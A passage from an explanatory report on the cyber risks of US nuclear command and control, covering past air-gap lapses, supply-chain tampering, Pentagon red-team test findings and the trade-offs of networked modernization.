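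According to Blair, President Obama then ordered investigators to keep looking for similar weaknesses, and they found that the missile silos had internet connections. Hackers might have used these connections to shut down the missiles' flight guidance systems, putting the missiles out of action for days or weeks. Crews would then have been unable to carry out valid launch orders, which would have violated the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The attack would not have let anyone launch a missile.

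Blair attributed the finding to "officials involved in the investigation", without naming them or citing a document. It seems to conflict with Weinstein's agreement in 2014 that the system was not on the internet, but both men could have been right. The Air Force had up to four years to remove the connections before Weinstein spoke. He may also have been thinking of the network that carries launch orders, while Blair was describing equipment at the silos. Kehler's assurance in 2013 that no known weakness would cut the president off from the forces is also compatible with Blair's account, since a flaw that disabled missiles in their silos would not have done that. Kehler's broader statement that he knew of no significant vulnerability is harder to reconcile with Blair's account, unless somebody had already fixed the problem.

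Blair also wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered that outside hackers could have gained control of the Navy radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. He learned of this from interviews with military officials, again unnamed. The Navy reportedly changed its procedures so that a submarine crew would not act on an unexpected launch order until a second source had confirmed it.

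A rule like that protects against a false order however the attacker got in, and the protection doesn't depend on the age of the equipment. But a crew that needs two confirmations is easier to prevent from acting on a real order than a crew that needs one. If Blair's accounts are accurate, both cases are examples of a forgotten connection across an air gap, and the people in charge of these systems were wrong for some time about how isolated the systems were.

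### Tampered parts, old and new

Sabotage through suppliers is older than Stuxnet, and Iran had probably suffered it before. Langner writes that saboteurs had earlier supplied the Iranian program with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish-made motor equipment at the Natanz pilot plant. Iran was an easy target because it bought much of its equipment through smugglers and kept changing suppliers. Lindsay notes that the scholar Thomas Rid found little to corroborate the most famous story of such sabotage, in which software doctored by the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982.

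Owners of obsolete computers face a milder form of Iran's problem. Once the manufacturer stops making a part, replacements have to come from old stock, resellers or workshops that make copies, and their history is harder to check. The SACCS repair shop avoids some of this risk by repairing its original circuit boards instead of replacing them. A board from the 1970s that has never left the building is also unlikely to contain anything planted by a present-day adversary. But SACCS has newer parts too. Its encryption equipment came from a contractor, as its solid-state storage presumably did, and each delivery was an opportunity for tampering that the older hardware would not have prevented.

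New equipment gives an attacker more such opportunities. In 2019, Borja and Ramana, two researchers at the University of British Columbia, pointed out that companies now often design, fabricate and assemble a single component in several countries. Someone involved could build in a hidden function that the buyer would find almost impossible to detect. The military could have its own parts made from scratch, but that takes more money and testing, so it tends to buy commercial ones. Borja and Ramana quote an Air Force budget document's plan to "maximize the use of off-the-shelf components" in replacing instruments for missile flight tests. Those instruments do not launch missiles, but the preference is typical. Blair also wrote that the country lacks adequate control over its nuclear supply chain, from design to maintenance.

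Contractors' software can also go wrong without an attacker. When the Air Force replaced the guidance computers in its land-based missiles in the 2000s, tests showed that the new ones steered inaccurately, and engineers traced the fault to how the software rounded numbers. Borja and Ramana suspect that the programmers had worked from incomplete specifications. That risk persists when some of the people writing the code may not see the classified details. Testing would be less likely to catch a change designed to stay hidden than a mistake like this one.

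The SolarWinds breach of 2020 showed that attackers can reach many organizations through a single supplier. The attackers, whom American officials linked to Russia, hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management program, and customers, including the Energy Department, installed it themselves. The department said the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected the essential national security functions of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for nuclear warheads. It also disconnected the software it knew to be vulnerable. Lin, writing in June 2021, was not fully reassured, because investigators were still learning what had happened and some vulnerable software might have remained in use.

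The agency does not transmit launch orders, so even a worse breach would not have given an intruder control of SACCS. Lin was concerned about a slower kind of harm, to the manufacture of warheads. The machines that shape a warhead's explosive components have no direct internet connection, but they need programs and measurements from databases on other computers. Someone who altered that data could make the machines cut parts slightly inaccurately, though Lin thought inspectors would probably notice.

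## Does networked modernization add more risk than it removes?

The Pentagon had decided to leave the old layout before *60 Minutes* made the floppy disks famous. On 27 February 2014, two months before the broadcast, Admiral Cecil Haney told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Strategic Command was moving away from "point-to-point hardwired systems" and toward "a networked IP-based national C3 architecture" (*Statement of Admiral C. D. Haney*, 2014). C3 is command, control and communications. He argued that building a new version of the old system would not be enough. He wanted nuclear communications to form the core of a broader national command system, survive a wider range of threats and give the president more time to decide. So when Weinstein told CBS that engineers advised keeping the missile force off the internet "for right now", the command above him was already planning a networked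 system.

Modernization replaces radios, satellites, aircraft and missiles as well as wires, and only some of that work adds network connections. Several of the programs Haney listed were radio upgrades, including a low-frequency radio for the E-4B flying command post and a very-low-frequency receiver for the B-2 bomber.

### What is changing, and how far it has got

The modernization plans cover nearly every part of NC3. Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* lists new warning radars, new infrared satellites to detect launches, new communications satellites, and replacements for the E-4B and for the E-6B, a Navy aircraft that relays orders. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers next-generation warning satellites and the E-6B's successor, the E-130J, among other costly programs. GAO found that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver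 a capability, which makes it hard to predict what attackers will be able to do by then.

For Sentinel, the largest project, the Air Force will build 24 launch centers and three wing command centers across five states and join them with roughly 5,000 miles of fiber-optic cable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say*. The missiles' exposure to cyberattack will depend partly on whether this private fiber carries dedicated circuits or a shared network.

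Sentinel is also late. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (February 2026) put the first flight in March 2028, about four years behind the original estimate, and the cost at $141 billion or more. The Air Force expects an earlier flight, according to the headline of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. The Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* targeted the end of 2026 for the decision that would let the program formally re-enter development, and the early 2030s for a first capability. GAO reported that the Air Force and its contractor had not finished designing the software, and that the Minuteman III might have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Old and new missiles may therefore be on alert together for many years, and the command system would have to reach both.

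### More connections

A shared network worries people because it can give an intruder direct access to more sites than dedicated lines would. Suppose nine sites each have a dedicated line to a tenth, which acts as a hub. An intruder at one of the nine can send traffic only to the hub. On a shared network, any site can send traffic to any other unless something blocks it, so the ten sites form 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2, to count each pair once), compared with nine connections in the hub design. The gap widens quickly with size. A hundred sites would need 99 lines to a hub but would form 4,950 pairs on a shared network.

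The sum counts possible routes, not the chance that an attack will succeed. It understates the risk at the hub, because an intruder who controls the hub can reach all nine other sites directly. The shared network can also have fewer routes than the sum assumes, because engineers can divide it into segments. If they split the ten sites into two groups of five and block all traffic between the groups, only 20 pairs remain. If they let each site exchange traffic only with the hub, the number falls back to nine. Encryption doesn't change the count, but it can allow a site to reject messages from anyone without the right key.

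Blocking traffic on a shared network is a less certain way to isolate a system than leaving it unconnected, because the blocking rules depend on software and on people who may misconfigure them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) illustrates the problem with the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, in which hackers took the details of 41 million customers. They got in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. Target's payment system had no direct internet connection, but it reportedly shared a network with another system that the hackers could reach.

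Government Executive's *Hacking Into Future Nuclear Weapons* points out that a nuclear network doesn't have to connect to the public internet either. Keeping it disconnected would shut out most casual attackers. But an attacker who got in through a memory stick or a contractor could reach more machines than on a set of dedicated lines.

### More complicated software

Lin expects added complexity to create at least as much new vulnerability as added connections do. Every extra function adds code, settings and exchanges with other programs, so a replacement system would lose the advantage of small programs. Better programming tools can offset this for a while, but Lin argues that users then ask for more functions. Users also tend to switch off security measures that get in the way of their work, so a well-protected design may not stay well protected in use.

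NC3 is already acquiring new functions. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton testified as head of Strategic Command that the command would use artificial intelligence to speed up human decision-making, while keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Congress had written a similar principle into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Human approval limits what a faulty program can do by itself, but protects less well against a program that gives the human wrong information.

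### New designs that few people have certified

A replacement starts without the old system's operating record, and Lin argues that systems are most vulnerable when they are new. Werner Dahm of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board told Government Executive at the end of 2016 that the service had not certified a new nuclear system in a long time. He said the replacements would have "some level of connectivity to the rest of the warfighting system", and he wasn't sure how much of the existing certification process would apply to them.

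The board spent 2017 studying this as a question of nuclear surety, which means the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, including proof that they work when ordered and only then. Government Executive's *As America's Nukes and Sensors Get More Connected* reported what James Chow, who succeeded Dahm as chairman, told reporters about the results. Chow said adversaries had become better at threatening nuclear systems through cyberattack and the supply chain, and that a shortage of resources might limit how many of the coming systems the Air Force could certify. Asked whether digital links made the job harder, he preferred to say, "It's more complicated." He also said new tools could reduce the risk, and that decision-makers needed ways to measure how well the tools worked.

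Chow raises a concern about resources. A new bomber, missile and cruise missile are arriving within a few years of each other, and all need the same scarce reviewers. A design that would be safe after careful examination might not be examined in time.

### Sharing networks with conventional forces

The Pentagon also wants to connect sensors and weapons from all the services in a single network, a concept called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. According to Lin, Hyten said in February 2020 that this network and NC3 were intertwined and that NC3 would operate in parts of it. Sharing a network saves money and helps commanders coordinate, but it also gives an intruder a possible route from a less protected conventional system to a nuclear one.

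Sharing equipment creates a second danger, even if no attacker tampers with a nuclear order. In a conventional war, each side has ordinary military reasons to attack the other's communications. If the same equipment carries nuclear orders, Lin warns, the attack may unintentionally weaken the nuclear system, and the victim may mistake it for preparation for a nuclear strike. Intrusions are especially easy to misread because spies and saboteurs break in the same way, and the victim cannot tell which it faces until the intruder acts. Some sharing is unavoidable because the satellites that would detect an intercontinental missile also detect the shorter-range missiles of a conventional war, and the United States is very unlikely to build two sets.

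An attacker could also do damage by creating doubt. Lin describes one who plants malicious code on several of an opponent's delivery systems, reveals some of it in a crisis and says there is more. The opponent would then have to guess how much of the threat was a bluff. Chatham House, a London think tank, warned in 2018 that each new digital component might create a new way to attack. One of its researchers, Beyza Unal, told Government Executive that tampering at the ground stations of the newer warning satellites could delay a warning or make it unreliable. These scenarios are based on how the systems are supposed to connect, and neither Lin nor Unal reported that anyone had carried one out.

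### What testers found in new weapons

The best public evidence about new military technology comes from tests of weapons still in development. GAO's 2018 review covered reports on cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017, in which Pentagon teams played the attacker. Nearly every major program that underwent operational testing had flaws that could have kept it from performing its mission.

The teams rarely needed sophisticated methods. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found that programs had installed commercial software without changing its default password, which anyone could look up online. One team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

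Defenders often did not notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team forced a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system's intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

GAO withheld the names of the systems for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them belonged to NC3. It also cautioned that each finding applied to one system on one date, and that programs could fix flaws before their weapons entered service. One system kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or people with physical access. Nuclear communications may also get stricter treatment than the average weapon. But the testers used only basic to moderate techniques, and Russia or China would try harder. GAO also thought the known flaws were probably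 a fraction of the total.

A larger gap in the review is that it did not put older systems through the same tests, so its results cannot show whether old or new systems are more secure. Networking does not itself cause bad passwords or ignored alarms, and an old system could have both. The tests do undermine any assumption that a new military system will be secure because its designers knew about hackers. Most program officials GAO interviewed believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic.

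GAO's later work suggests slow improvement. In 2021, GAO found that of the four services it reviewed, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts. That is mildly encouraging for SACCS, which the Air Force runs. But GAO's July 2026 assessment found that the Air Force would run important cybersecurity tests on two B-52 upgrades, new engines and a new radar, only after production had begun. Pentagon guidance had recommended testing earlier, when flaws are easier to fix. The B-52 carries nuclear weapons, and the radar is meant to support both its nuclear and conventional missions.

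### The case for modernizing anyway

The old system won't keep working as it does today, yet the critics compare a future network with the old system's current performance. Hyten warned in 2019 that the old system would become doubtful in about a decade, which is now roughly three years away, and the replacement for SACCS has already missed its 2023 date.

The old system also faces threats that an air gap does nothing to stop. Satellites were much safer from attack when NC3 last had a major upgrade. China is now deploying weapons that threaten American command satellites, Hays writes, and Russia may be preparing to put nuclear weapons in low orbit. Isolation protects a computer in Nebraska from remote intruders, but it can't replace the warning data that the computer's users would lose with a satellite. A network with several physical routes can send a message around a broken link. (The 45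 pairs in the example above do not provide this on their own, because all of their traffic might still run over the same nine cables.)

A limited nuclear war would place similar demands on the system. Lin, drawing on a 2019 report by the Mitchell Institute and the research organization MITRE, explains that a few nuclear explosions in one region could damage the local warning and communications equipment of the United States and its allies. The president might then have to consult those allies and direct further operations through whatever equipment still worked. Cold War planners did not design the system mainly for that kind of conflict.

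Networked sensors could also give leaders more time to decide. Government Executive reported that sharing data among more sensors can help officers confirm an attack sooner or recognize a false alarm. The newer warning satellites carry one sensor to scan wide areas and another to zoom in on a suspected launch. Lin considers short decision times a cyber risk in themselves, since operators with a few extra minutes can check whether someone has corrupted their information. He also notes that the American system produced several false warnings of Soviet attack that were not caused by hacking.

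Modern equipment can also have better defenses. It can record activity, flag anything unusual, verify who sent a message and be patched when someone finds a flaw. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, called for better authentication and data integrity for this reason. How much these features help depends on the people using them. In several of the tests that GAO reviewed, the system had logged the intrusion but nobody had read the log. Security updates were also slow. Officials in one program were supposed to install them within 21 days of release, but fully testing one could take months because a mistake in an aircraft or missile is far more serious than one in an email system.

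AI probably makes that delay more dangerous. AI tools can help people search programs for exploitable mistakes and compare an update with the previous version to find what it repaired. Defenders have an advantage before a system enters service because they have the source code and can search it first. Afterward, an attacker may need only days to exploit a flaw that the military will take months to fix. AI therefore strengthens the case for modernization if the Air Force uses it to check code before release and can install repairs quickly. Otherwise, it may help attackers more than defenders. On a closed network, an attacker would still have to find a way to deliver the exploit.

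Hays expects digital equipment to make NC3 faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses in computer networks and radio communications. He also worries about divided authority. The head of Strategic Command formally leads the whole NC3 effort, but other organizations are still responsible for many of its parts. Each office can therefore make a sensible decision about its own system while nobody examines the combined effect of the connections between systems.

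### Keeping what worked

Lin would replace the old system with a fairly simple one that does only the minimum that nuclear operations require. He would first define that minimum, based on the thin line of survivable links to the president. Designers could add functions later, after weighing the security cost of each. A bomber crew might manage without reporting battle damage or receiving new targets in flight, for example. Some complicated features should stay, such as the sensors that keep a warhead from exploding until it has experienced the physical conditions of a real delivery.

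The same minimum could also serve as an independent backup if an attacker compromised the main system. If the two systems shared a supplier, an encryption device or a maintenance laptop, they could fail together, so the backup might need different equipment and perhaps the old dedicated lines.

Lin also proposes running old and new components in parallel for a long period and checking the new outputs against the old. This would begin to give the replacement the operating record it lacks. He admits that it would be expensive and difficult. The old equipment would also have to last, which Hyten doubted, and someone would have to decide in advance which output to rely on when the two differed. The long overlap between Minuteman and Sentinel may force the Air Force to maintain old and new equipment together anyway. But that alone would not provide a controlled comparison, and GAO warned that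 connecting a secure new system to a weaker old one puts the new one at risk.

The individual services buy most NC3 equipment, and Lin expects them to favor their conventional forces in the many small decisions that shape a shared network. He proposes giving Strategic Command its own funds for the nuclear mission. He also proposes that operators keep practicing essential tasks by hand, such as planning the in-flight refueling of bombers, so that they can notice when a computer gives a wrong answer and carry on without it.

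All of this needs testing by people who are free to act like a real enemy. Lin watched an Army exercise in which the opposing team was supposed to invent its own tactics, but its members told him that the rules tightly restricted what they could do with computers. He wants such teams to have the time, resources and freedom of a determined state, and to report to outside overseers as well as to program managers, who have reasons to play down bad news. The yearly assessment of nuclear command and control that Congress has required since fiscal 2018 would be an obvious place for this testing, because it could track the same weaknesses from year to year. Programs also have to fix the weaknesses that testers find. In one weapon program that GAO reviewed, an assessment identified 20 vulnerabilities, and when testers returned, the program had corrected only one. They used the others to take control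 again, and officials blamed a contractor's error.
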